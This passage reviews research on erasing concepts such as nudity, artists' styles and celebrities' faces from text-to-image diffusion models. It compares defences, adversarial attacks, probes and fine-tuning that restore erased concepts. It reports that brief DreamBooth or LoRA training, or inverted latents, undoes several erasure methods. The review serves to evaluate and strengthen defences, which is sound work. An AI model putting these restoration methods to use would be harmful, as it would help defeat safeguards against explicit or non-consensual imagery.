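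Zhang and colleagues then added a penalty for altering the model's response to a set of unrelated prompts, and retrained the text encoder instead of the U-Net. They found that these changes made the removal more robust and did less damage to the model, and that the new encoder could be plugged into other diffusion models.

Two other methods in this line of work are RECE (2024) and STEREO (2025). RECE strengthens a closed-form edit like UCE's against inputs that restore the concept. According to *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), STEREO alternates between searching for such inputs and erasing again. Nearly every later paper uses all three methods as baselines.

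### How AEGIS works

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) begin by diagnosing why ESD is easy to attack. They compared the noise that a model predicts for "nudity" with its predictions for four related words. Erasing "nudity" with ESD changed the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" a good deal, but changed those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" much less. They argue that this is because "nudity" lies towards the edge of a cluster of related meanings, while successful attacks land near its centre.

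AEGIS therefore gives ESD a different training target and updates it throughout training. In each of 1,000 rounds, it first adjusts this adversarial erasure target, an artificial embedding $c'$, so that the original model's output for $c'$ moves closer to the original and edited models' outputs for the word "nudity". That should bring $c'$ close to the centre of the cluster, although the paper's measurements are only consistent with this hypothesis and don't prove it.

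The program then puts $c'$ into ESD's formula where the word used to be:

$$\text{target} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c') - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\right]$$

As before, $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones. A second artificial embedding simulates the attack, and training moves the edited model's prediction for that embedding towards the target. The gradient of this erasing loss, $g_e$, measures how the loss changes with each weight.

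The last part protects everything else. AdvUnlearn does this with a set of unrelated prompts, but any such set covers only a little of what the model can draw. AEGIS uses no prompts for this purpose and simply discourages the weights from drifting. Its penalty is $\frac{1}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2$, which has the gradient $g_r = \theta - \theta^*$. The two goals conflict when $g_e \cdot g_r$ is negative, because the erasing step would then carry the weights further from where they started. In that case the program replaces $g_e$ with

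$$\hat{g} = g_e - \omega\,\frac{g_e \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\,g_r$$

This is the gradient projection. At $\omega = 1$ it cancels the part of the step that points directly away from the original weights, and at $\omega = 0$ it changes nothing. The program starts $\omega$ at 0 so that erasure comes first, and raises $\omega$ as conflicts appear.

A model with two weights is enough to see the effect. Suppose the first weight is now 2 above its original value and the second hasn't moved, so $g_r = (2, 0)$, and suppose $g_e = (-3, 4)$. Training subtracts the gradient, so the plain step would push the first weight up even further. The product $g_e \cdot g_r$ is −6 and $\lVert g_r \rVert^2$ is 4, which gives

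$$\hat{g} = (-3,\ 4) + 1.5 \times (2,\ 0) = (0,\ 4)$$

The erasure step still changes the second weight by the full amount while leaving the first unchanged. The paper also proves that the correction cannot turn a step against the erasure if the loss is convex (roughly, if it has a single valley). Li and colleagues accept that a U-Net's loss is not convex, and treat the proofs as guidance for design.

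AEGIS was compared with older methods by erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using NudeNet to detect it in the generated images. The attacks P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk use the erased model's weights, while Ring-A-Bell works without them.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| UCE | 93.6% | 79.6% | 33.1% | 17.10 | 0.309 |
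| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| RECE | 87.3% | 72.5% | 13.4% | 17.61 | 0.294 |
| AdvUnlearn (U-Net) | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| Receler | 65.5% | 64.8% | 20.4% | 17.26 | 0.297 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.27 | 0.286 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.43 | 0.303 |

SalUn comes closest to being robust, but its FID is twice the original model's. Receler resisted adversarial text in M-ErasureBench, but here it fails about two-thirds of the time against the two attacks that can use its weights.

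Both new parts of AEGIS make attacks less successful. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds 8.5% of the time against the full method, but 52.1% of the time without the adversarial erasure target. With the penalty on drift but without the projection, the rate is 26.2% and the FID worsens to 19.84. Training takes about two hours on one graphics card, twice as long as ESD, compared with the 31 hours that Li and colleagues measured for AdvUnlearn.

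The results are weaker for concepts other than nudity and on models other than Stable Diffusion 1.4. P4D still recovers Van Gogh's style 36% of the time and churches 28% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder and different training data, the nudity rates are about three times as high as on 1.4, at 35.9% for P4D and 26.8% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The paper's figures also call for some caution, because its appendix text gives SalUn a 12% attack success rate on garbage trucks, while the table beside it gives 64% and 42% for the two attacks tested.

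### Three later defences

Three more papers from 2026 each change a different part of the model.

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the text encoder, as AdvUnlearn does, but without generating any attacks. A language model wrote 50 explicit prompts and five harmless versions of each, for example one that keeps a woman in a garden but puts her in a summer dress. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell the encodings of explicit prompts from those of harmless ones, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. A second loss term keeps the encodings of harmless prompts close to the originals, and the whole process takes five seconds.

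The paper justifies this with a bound. Let $R_c$ be the share of explicit prompts that still produce the concept and $R_h$ the share of harmless prompts that do. Then

$$R_c \le R_h + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

where $\frac{1}{2}d$ is the largest gap, over a broad class of classifiers, between how often a classifier flags the encoded explicit prompts and how often it flags the harmless ones. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time and the gap is 3 percentage points, explicit prompts can produce it at most 4% of the time. But the bound covers prompts drawn from the same population as the explicit ones. An attacker is free to choose something outside that population, so the defence still has to prove itself in tests.

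With TEA applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, three published sets of attack prompts produced nudity 1.1% of the time on average, compared with 92.6% for the original model and 1.4% with AdvUnlearn. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a newer transformer model, TEA lowered the rate from 42.8% to 7.5%, while the two rival methods left it at about 25%. TEA does not change the image network, so someone with the weights could undo the removal by restoring the original encoder.

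In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) edit the model by formula, as UCE does, but their method, PARSE, finds the words to erase automatically. It measures how each entry in the text encoder's vocabulary steers the denoising and selects those that steer it as the target does. It also checks sample images and removes false matches, such as "fruit" when the target is "apple". All other entries go on a list to preserve.

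PARSE then works on the values in cross-attention. From the directions it wants to erase, it first subtracts whatever they share with the preserved ones. If the columns of $E$ are the directions that remain, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the program multiplies every value by

$$P = I - EE^T$$

This removes those directions from any input at all. In the previous section's example, UCE left the unlisted painter's name with an output of (0.8, 0, 0.6). If the first number, the signal to draw a naked body, is the direction to erase, PARSE turns that output into (0, 0, 0.6), provided that the input is not on the list to preserve. (That list averages about 40,000 entries. So many vectors would normally fill a space of at most 1,280 dimensions and leave nothing to erase, so the program presumably keeps only the main directions.)

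In up to five further rounds, PARSE looks for learned embeddings that still restore the concept and erases their directions too, if they are new enough. With this stage, UnlearnDiffAtk recovers nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 5.4% of attempts, compared with 27% without it. STEREO also scored 5.4% in the same test, but its FID was 16.71, while PARSE's was 14.24, almost the same as the original model's 14.23.

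VisualErase changes what the model does with pictures. For nudity, Xiang and colleagues prepared 109 pairs, each made of a nude image and a copy on which an editing model had painted clothes. If $z$ is the latent of the nude image and $z'$ that of the clothed copy, the program adds noise $\epsilon$ to the first as usual, giving $z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$. Then it trains the network to predict

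$$\frac{z_t - \alpha_t z'}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}(z - z')$$

As the right-hand side shows, the network learns to treat the difference between the nude and the clothed picture as more noise to remove. It is trained with both the image's prompt and an empty one, so what it learns doesn't depend on the prompt. Another term keeps the network from changing how it processes the clothed copies.

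Xiang and colleagues ran seven attacks, including one that uses learned embeddings and another, TINA+, that uses inverted latents and no text. The highest success rate was 0.1% for nudity, 0% for Van Gogh's style and 8% for Taylor Swift's face. For nudity, TINA+ succeeded 47.5% of the time against STEREO and 42.4% of the time against the original model.

### The same method scores differently in different papers

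Three of these papers report quite different results for UnlearnDiffAtk, even though all three ran it on the same older methods, with nudity erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Li and colleagues | Saha and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues, NudeNet | Xiang and colleagues, own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 82.2% | 100% | 39.8% |
| ESD | 73.2% | 44.2% | 76.1% | 5.6% |
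| RECE | 72.5% | 54.0% | 63.4% | 2.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.8% | 5.4% | 23.2% | 0.7% |
| STEREO | 14.1% | 5.4% | 25.4% | 0.0% |

One reason is that papers sometimes test different versions of a method under the same name. Li and colleagues applied every method to the U-Net to keep the comparison consistent, so their 64.8% is not a fair measure of the robustness of the AdvUnlearn version that its inventors recommend.

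The choice of detector affects the results even more. In the last two columns, the same ESD images give a rate of 76.1% or 5.6%, depending on the detector. Xiang and colleagues noticed that NudeNet flags bare male chests, armour, puppets and blurred patches, so they built a stricter test that counts an attack as successful only if breasts, genitals or bare buttocks are recognisable. The test combines NudeNet with two questions to an AI model that can interpret images. On VisualErase itself, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases under UnlearnDiffAtk, and the stricter test flagged none.

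Their complaint about NudeNet is convincing, and the paper shows examples of its mistakes. But the replacement detector misses some nudity. On 83 images with known answers, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity, and the researchers had set its thresholds on those same images. Switching detectors also improves their method's ranking. By NudeNet's count, VisualErase's rate is 30.5%, worse than AdvUnlearn's 23.2% and STEREO's 25.4%. Each method's true rate probably lies between its figures in the two columns. A law that covers suggestive or partly clothed images would require another detector.

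The sets of prompts also differ, sometimes within one table. VisualErase's 30.5% is a share of 118 cases, but the percentages for most of the older methods only make sense as shares of 142. TEA's main results use fixed lists of attack prompts, which are easier to withstand than searching for new prompts against each erased model. P4D succeeds against AdvUnlearn 1.1% of the time in Farashah and colleagues' version and 80.1% in Li and colleagues', although the choice between text encoder and U-Net must account for part of the difference.

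### Attacks the defences had not met

All four of the newest defences were tested against existing attacks. Several of these attacks search for prompts that work against the specific erased model, which is a serious test, but they were designed with older defences in mind.

A model that resists one kind of attack can still be vulnerable to another. AdvUnlearn was trained against adversarial prompts and resists them well, but CCE, an attack that uses learned embeddings, succeeds against it 67.7% of the time according to Saha and colleagues, and 49.3% of the time by Xiang and colleagues' stricter test. STEREO closed most of that gap by searching for such embeddings during training. When the target was Taylor Swift's face, six attacks had a 0% success rate against STEREO, but TINA+, a later attack that uses no text, succeeded 94% of the time.

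The new methods do well against the kinds of attack that influenced their design. PARSE searches for learned embeddings while it erases, and CCE, an attack of the same family, succeeds against it only 3.4% of the time. VisualErase trains how the model behaves with an empty prompt, the same behaviour TINA+ exploits, and the same research group invented both. This doesn't make the results wrong, and VisualErase withstood seven attacks without using any in training. But each earlier defence also looked strong until somebody tried a different type of input. TEA was tested against versions of three attacks that use the model's weights, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4% of the time. Farashah and colleagues leave open whether TEA would survive further training, which is a different kind of attack from any prompt.

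### What robustness costs in image quality

Early adversarial training made images plainly worse. The newer methods report much smaller losses, here for nudity, with CLIP scores multiplied by 100:

| Defence and base model | FID before | FID after | CLIP score before | CLIP score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 16.70 | 17.43 | 31.1 | 30.3 |
| PARSE, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.23 | 14.24 | 31.4 | 31.3 |
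| VisualErase, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| TEA, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | 13.96 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| TEA, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | – | 11.03 | 32.3 | 31.1 |

The scores can be compared only within a row, because the papers use different numbers of images and different versions of the scores. TEA's paper gives no FID for the original models, probably because its FID compares each edited model's images with the original model's rather than with real photographs.

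By these averages the trade-off has become mild, and for PARSE it has almost vanished, but some of it remains. Li and colleagues concede that AEGIS makes the model less useful. TEA's gain in robustness on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large comes with a lower CLIP score than either rival's. Xiang and colleagues needed the term that protects the clothed copies, or its equivalent for other concepts, to limit the loss in image quality. When they erased Van Gogh's style, the FID rose from 14.0 to 14.7 with the term and to 22.0 without it.

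Saha and colleagues propose to settle such comparisons with a single number, the Balanced Erasure Utility Score (BEUS). It converts the attack success rate and the FID into scores between 0 and 1 and takes their harmonic mean:

$$a = 1 - \frac{\text{ASR}}{100}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1 + \log(1 + \text{FID})}, \qquad \text{BEUS} = \frac{2af}{a + f}$$

A harmonic mean gives a low score to a method that does well on only one of the two measures. But using the logarithm involves a judgement about how much quality matters. With natural logarithms, a perfect defence that left the FID at 14.23 would score only 0.42. Doubling the FID would lower that score by about 0.05, as would letting 40% of attacks through. A provider that has to keep a concept out of its service is unlikely to consider those two failures equally serious, so the separate figures are more useful than the combined one.

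These averages also miss damage to concepts close to the target. Saha and colleagues show that after several older methods erase "garbage truck", the model can no longer draw a tow truck, while after PARSE it still can. Farashah and colleagues measured the same effect with faces. After TEA erased one celebrity, a face classifier recognised the right person in 89.7% of images of 100 other celebrities, compared with 89.8% for the original model. After TEA erased ten, this fell to 82.6%.

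## Testing whether the concept is gone or only harder to reach

When an attack on an erased model fails, a different kind of input may still succeed. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, therefore asked what erasure changes in the model, and built tests that don't depend on finding a clever prompt. (The lead author, Kevin Lu, is not the Lu behind MACE.)

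### Two accounts of what erasure does

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model draws an image $x$ when given a prompt $c$ is

$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the model draws the image with no prompt, and $P(c \mid x)$ measures how strongly the model connects the image with the prompt. Lowering either factor stops the word "church" from producing churches.

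In the first account, guidance-based avoidance, the word "church" now steers generation somewhere else, but the model can still draw a church if something else leads it there. In the second, destruction-based removal, the word still steers towards churches, but $P(x)$ itself falls, so the model is much less likely to draw one by any route.

An invented example shows why testing with prompts cannot distinguish avoidance from destruction. Suppose a model draws a church in 1 of every 1,000 unprompted images, and the word "church" multiplies the odds by 9,000, raising the chance to about 90%. Avoidance might cut the multiplier to 1, so that the prompt produces a church once in 1,000 images. Destruction might leave the multiplier alone but cut the unprompted chance to one in nine million, and the prompt would then produce churches at about the same rate. Without the prompt, the model that avoids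 churches would still draw them 9,000 times as often as the model whose concept was destroyed.

### The probes

The preprint of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* covers seven erasure methods and 13 concepts. Ten are objects, such as churches, parachutes and French horns, and three are the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The concepts do not include nudity. Five of the methods are ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, RECE and STEREO. The sixth, Gradient Ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on 500 pictures of the concept, so the model gets worse at predicting the noise added to them. The seventh, Task Vector, trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.

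Two probes give the erased model visual context. Inpainting removes the central fifth of a picture of the concept and has the erased model fill the gap. A classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the original model, but the classification also covered the part of the picture that was never removed. The CLIP scores are more informative because they cover only the filled area. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. Diffusion completion tests whether the erased model will finish an image of the concept, such as a church, that the original model started. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest.

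The standard sampler for these models adds no randomness after the initial noise. The noise probe keeps the ordinary prompt but adds extra noise at each step, so generation can reach regions that the erased model would normally avoid. Other standard samplers, which add a moderate amount of noise, already recovered the objects in 13% to 21% of images for ESD and UCE.

For classifier guidance, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a partly denoised image contains the concept. At each denoising step, the classifier's gradient is used to steer the image towards a higher probability. This tests whether the model can still produce the concept when guided by something other than text.

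The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object or, in the last column, objects the method was not meant to erase. The rates for classifier guidance, and most of those for extra noise, come from an online summary of the published version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, which has no row for ESD-u.

| Method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Original model's first 10 steps | Extra noise | Classifier guidance | Classifier and noise | Other objects |
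|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | – | – | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% | 52.8% |
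| Gradient Ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 52.2% |

The noise probe's rates can't be compared directly with those for plain prompts, because CLIP picked the best of 24 images for each prompt in the probe. UCE's model draws the object from 4.4% of plain prompts. If each attempt independently had that chance, at least one of 24 would succeed 66% of the time. The probe's rate was only 21.9%, so this calculation is clearly too crude, but a fair comparison would still give plain prompts 24 attempts.

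The last probe, concept tracing, examines what the model generates in place of the concept. The researchers prompted the model with the concept's name at increasing strengths of erasure and tracked how the images changed. With Gradient Ascent and Task Vector, the concept degraded gradually and the images ended up showing something similar to it. With ESD, the change was abrupt and the replacements were varied, much like the images the model generates without a prompt.

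### Which methods fit which account

The results for UCE and both versions of ESD fit avoidance. Plain prompts rarely produce the object, but every other route in the table often recovers it. This is unsurprising, since UCE edits only how the model processes the prompt, and ESD trains the model on its response to the concept's name.

Gradient Ascent shows the strongest evidence of destroying the concept, because no probe in the table gets above 4.1%. But its model is also worse at drawing other things, so general damage may explain part of its resistance to the probes. Still, the model has clearly lost something specific, because it draws other objects half the time and the erased one almost never.

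The other three methods are harder to classify. Lu and colleagues group Task Vector with the destructive methods, but classifier guidance recovers its erased objects 30% of the time. STEREO withstands learned embeddings and extra noise, but when the original model generates the first 10 steps of an image, STEREO completes the erased object a fifth of the time. This falls to 3% when the original model generates only the first 5 steps. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against RECE only 7.2% of the time, but RECE is vulnerable to learned embeddings and half-finished images.

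A model unlearned with Task Vector can do well on prompt tests and still keep much of its ability to generate the erased object. Plain prompts produced the object in 2.2% of images, UnlearnDiffAtk in 10.3% and a learned embedding in 6.2%, but classifier guidance with extra noise produced it in 35.1%. The difference may not matter for a hosted service, whose users cannot access the denoising steps, but it does for an open-weight model.

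### Does the probe supply the concept?

Most of the probes give the model some information about what a church looks like, so a recovered church doesn't always prove that the model had stored that information itself. Inpainting supplies most of the picture, and completion supplies a rough layout. The guiding classifier and the learned embedding have both been trained on pictures of the concept. The noise probe adds the least information. Choosing one image out of 24 conveys less than 5 bits, which is far too little to describe a church, so the probe's successes are good evidence of stored ability even if its success rates are inflated.

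After ten steps by the original model, Gradient Ascent's model produces a church 3% of the time and UCE's does so 62% of the time. The original model's ten steps are therefore not enough on their own to produce a church, and much of the difference between the two methods must come from the erased models. Inpainting accuracy doesn't support the same conclusion, because even Gradient Ascent's model scores 62% on it.

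Gradient Ascent is still an imperfect yardstick. It trains a model to be bad at churches, whereas a model that had simply never seen one might do a passable job of finishing a building with a tower. The proper control is a second model with the same design and training data except for the concept. If $R$ is a probe's success rate, a rough measure of how much ability remains is

$$\frac{R_{\text{erased}} - R_{\text{never trained}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{never trained}}}$$

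How much of a concept appears to survive erasure can depend heavily on the control, a model never trained on that concept. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested ten objects erased with ESD and used learned embeddings to raise a classifier's recognition of them from 0.2% to 60.1%. The original model scored 77.9% from plain prompts, which can serve as a rough ceiling. If the same attack succeeded 5% of the time on the control, about three-quarters of the ability would have survived erasure, compared with just over a third if it succeeded 50% of the time.

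The preprint by Lu and colleagues has no control model that was never trained on the concept, but Pham and colleagues ran a small control of this kind for learned embeddings. They trained two diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. Learned embeddings were worse at producing zeros from the second model. They also tested four film characters on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. In a large image collection of the kind used to train it, they found many images of Sonic and Miles Morales, few or none of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spiderman 2099, whose film came out after the collection. The embeddings reproduced Sonic and Miles Morales much better than the other two.

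Both results suggest that a learned embedding mostly finds what a model has already learned. But the paper shows sample pictures rather than the success rates the formula needs, and handwritten digits are far simpler than photographs. "Worse" can also still include partial success, and people use learned embeddings to make a model generate a particular dog that wasn't in its training data.

Pham and colleagues add that an embedding fitted to a model with Van Gogh's style erased also produces that style in the original model. They take this as a sign that erasure only changed which embedding produces the concept. The result rules out an embedding that exploits a quirk of the erased model. But an embedding that only described the style, for example as thick swirling strokes in blue and yellow, would also work in both models.

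Training a large image model without churches would be expensive, but the Spiderman 2099 example suggests a cheaper control. A tester could run each probe on an unedited model, using characters or products that appeared after its training data was collected. Any success would measure what the probe supplies or what the model can piece together from similar things.

### When an untrained network also passes

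The same doubt applies to inverted latents, the starting noise that a tester works out from a finished picture. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) found starting noise that makes models produce high-quality images of concepts that had been erased from them, and suggested that complete erasure may be intractable. But the starting noise contains as many numbers as the compressed image, so it is large enough to hold the entire picture, and the model might contribute very little.

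In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of probe on an untrained network with random weights. Ordinary inversion "recovered" Van Gogh's style from it 48% of the time and Taylor Swift's face 86% of the time. With the group's earlier, more precise probe, the rates rose to 60% and 88%. Recovering a concept with these probes therefore doesn't prove that the model still contains it.

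TINA+ fixes this by restricting the path that the probe may take. In normal diffusion, the overall size of the numbers in the latent changes on a known schedule as noise builds up. In the random network, that size collapsed, so TINA+ penalises paths on which this happens. With the penalty, both false recovery rates fell to zero.

On trained models the restricted probe still succeeded. It recovered nudity from 74% to 100% of cases across eight erasure methods. Against STEREO, five text-based attacks never recovered the faces of Elon Musk or Adam Lambert, but TINA+ recovered them 46% and 64% of the time. It also works on a newer design. After ESD had erased parachutes from PixArt, a transformer model, plain prompts produced none, while TINA+ recovered 42 out of 50. (NudeNet judged the nudity results. By the VisualErase paper's stricter test, the rate against STEREO is about half as high.)

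Xiang and colleagues conclude that erasure usually cuts the link between words and pictures and leaves the visual knowledge in place. That agrees with what Lu and colleagues found for UCE and ESD, but the random-network control is too weak to prove it. A random network cannot draw anything, whereas a model that had never seen Taylor Swift could still draw faces, blond hair and stage lights. Inversion can evidently rebuild a face the model has never learned, since people routinely use it to edit photographs of strangers. Xiang and colleagues also designed the penalty to exclude the failure they had seen in the random network, which makes the zeros weaker evidence.

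TINA+'s success rates give another reason for doubt, because they hardly depend on the erasure method. TINA+ recovers nudity 100% of the time from models erased with Forget-Me-Not, a weak method, and 97% of the time from those erased with STEREO, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk's rates are 98% and 25%. Perhaps none of these methods alters the model's visual knowledge of nudity, or perhaps TINA+ can rebuild a nude picture with almost any competent image model. VisualErase does hold TINA+ to nearly zero, but it trains the model to treat nudity as noise. Like Gradient Ascent, it may therefore make nudity harder to recover than it would be from a model that had never learned the concept.

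Xiang and colleagues also examined the activity inside models from which ESD had erased churches, parachutes, garbage trucks or tench, a kind of fish. When TINA+ regenerated pictures of these concepts, the activity formed a separate cluster for each one. The researchers took this as a sign that concept-related representations remained. But each concept had been erased from a separate copy of the model, so some of the separation may reflect differences between the four copies.

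All of these probes leave the model's weights as they are. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) asks the same question by fine-tuning the erased model.

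## How fine-tuning restores erased concepts

Many people fine-tune image models for harmless reasons, such as drawing a company's products or imitating an illustrator's style. This training changes the model's weights, so it can undo an erasure. Some researchers have restored erased concepts on purpose to see how much work it takes. Others have trained erased models on harmless images and found that the concept came back.

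### Restoring a concept on purpose

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Ping Liu and Chi Zhang used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tried to restore each concept with DreamBooth, a popular method for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, and with ESD's own training run in reverse, which steers the model towards the concept. Each method took at most 500 training steps. They timed the restoration of one object, the cassette player, on a single consumer graphics card. DreamBooth took about four minutes and reversed ESD about six.

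The table shows how often a classifier recognised the objects, averaged over all ten:

| Erased with | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Results for individual concepts differed widely from the averages. On models erased with UCE, reversed ESD made French horns recognisable in 99% of images but tench in only 4.5%. UCE had hardly erased golf balls, which were still recognisable in 68.5% of images, and DreamBooth then lowered that to 15%.

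Liu and Zhang used CLIP scores to measure how well images matched a description of each painter's style. The average score fell from 0.219 to 0.093 when ESD erased the styles, and reversed ESD brought it back to 0.217. The images from reversed ESD also looked very similar to the original model's, while DreamBooth's varied more. DreamBooth's style scores averaged 0.67, three times the original model's, so they are weak evidence that it restored what the model could do before.

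Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. Their results clearly show that an erased concept is easy to restore, but they are weaker evidence that it remained in the model after erasure. DreamBooth trains the model on pictures of the concept, and the formula for reversed ESD appears to take its training target from the original model. If so, the original model supplied the information that the erased model had lost. Liu and Zhang also had no control model that had never learned the objects.

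In a newer, broader comparison, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) erased Van Gogh's style with six methods. They then froze each model and trained a LoRA add-on for 100 steps on pictures in his style. Afterwards, the style appeared in between 81.5% and 98.5% of images from the models treated with ESD, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune (which deletes selected weights). It appeared in every image from the model treated with CeFlune, the paper's own method. CeFlune had resisted adversarial inputs better than the other methods tested in the paper, so a method can resist such inputs well and still be undone by brief fine-tuning.

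AdvUnlearn resisted the add-on best, with the style appearing in 27.5% of images. This may be because AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, while the add-on changed only the image network.

### Concepts that return by accident

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) named the return of an erased concept after harmless training "concept resurgence". They tested seven erasure methods on four tasks: erasing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object, and unsafe content (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, but not nudity). They then fine-tuned each model on other images of the same general kind. For example, after erasing the celebrities, they trained the model for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten other famous people.

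The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the erased concept before and after this training. SDD is closely related to ESD. SalUn and SHS retrain only the weights that matter most for the concept.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% to 95% | 0% to 10% | 19% to 99% | 55% to 84% |
| SDD | 56% to 97% | 0% to 10% | 0% to 36% | – |
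| SHS | 8% to 89% | 0% to 13% | 40% to 100% | 40% to 85% |
| SalUn | 36% to 94% | 0% to 10% | 83% to 91% | 84% to 87% |
| EraseDiff | 0% to 69% | 0% to 37% | 0% to 100% | 32% to 88% |
| MACE | 4% to 39% | 10% to 27% | 5% to 3% | 28% to 32% |
| UCE | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 2% to 3% | 65% to 67% |

For five of the seven methods, harmless fine-tuning undid most of the celebrity erasure. The Iron Man figures are less certain because they rest on only five prompts. Some of the stable results in the table don't show robust erasure, because little had been erased in the first place. UCE's rate for unsafe content barely changed, but it was already 65% before fine-tuning, and SalUn had largely failed to erase the objects. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD's rate for unsafe content rose from 16% to 78%.

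Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for conditions that make an erased concept more likely to return. The type of edit mattered most: UCE's closed-form edit held up far better than the methods that erase by training, and MACE, which does both, fell in between. With ESD, concepts came back more strongly as the number of erased concepts grew, but the other six methods did not show this effect. Concepts also returned more strongly with more training pictures and more steps, though small numbers of each were enough to bring them back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of training brought recognisable faces back in 12% of images.

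After fine-tuning, models occasionally produced the erased concept in response to prompts that didn't mention it. For example, a model with cars erased generated a car when given the prompt "a photo of an airplane". This happened for less than 1% of 2,000 prompts with every method.

*Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures for nudity. On sexual prompts from I2P, NudeNet flagged 36% of the images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. AdvUnlearn cut this to 1.8%, but after 200 steps of training on harmless images from DiffusionDB, a public collection, the rate rose back to 29.8%. AdvUnlearn had been the most durable method in the Van Gogh test, so resistance to one kind of training evidently doesn't carry over to another.

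Fine-tuning UCE models on pictures of other celebrities left the erasures almost intact, but fine-tuning aimed at the erased concept restored most of Van Gogh's style and about half of Liu and Zhang's objects. A provider that tests UCE only with harmless fine-tuning would therefore overestimate its robustness.

### Why so little training is enough

For UCE, the algebra shows how small the edit is. Suppose the method erases one phrase with the embedding $c$ and gives it the replacement output $v^*$. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one leaves

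$$W - W_{\text{old}} = (v^* - W_{\text{old}}\,c)\,(M^{-1}c)^T$$

where $M$ is the second bracket in UCE's formula. The right-hand side is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, however large the matrix is. Subtracting the same product restores the old matrix exactly. In the earlier example with three-dimensional embeddings, this means adding (0.91, −0.91, 0) to the column for "nudity". A LoRA is itself a sum of a few such products, so even a tiny one has room to cancel the edit. Someone without the original weights can't calculate the product directly, but training on pictures of the concept can find one with a similar effect.

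ESD spreads its changes much more widely than UCE. Li, Liu and colleagues count 76% of the model's parameters as involved in erasing parachutes with ESD, compared with 1.8% with UCE. Yet ESD's erasures are just as easy to reverse, because changing many weights doesn't help much if each one moves only slightly.

In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute this recovery to where the weights end up after erasure. Most training-based erasure methods try to preserve the model's other abilities, which keeps the weights close to their original values. The erasure objective moves the weights away from the point where ordinary training had converged, but doesn't give them a new stable point. When someone resumes ordinary training, even on other subjects, the weights tend to move back toward their original values.

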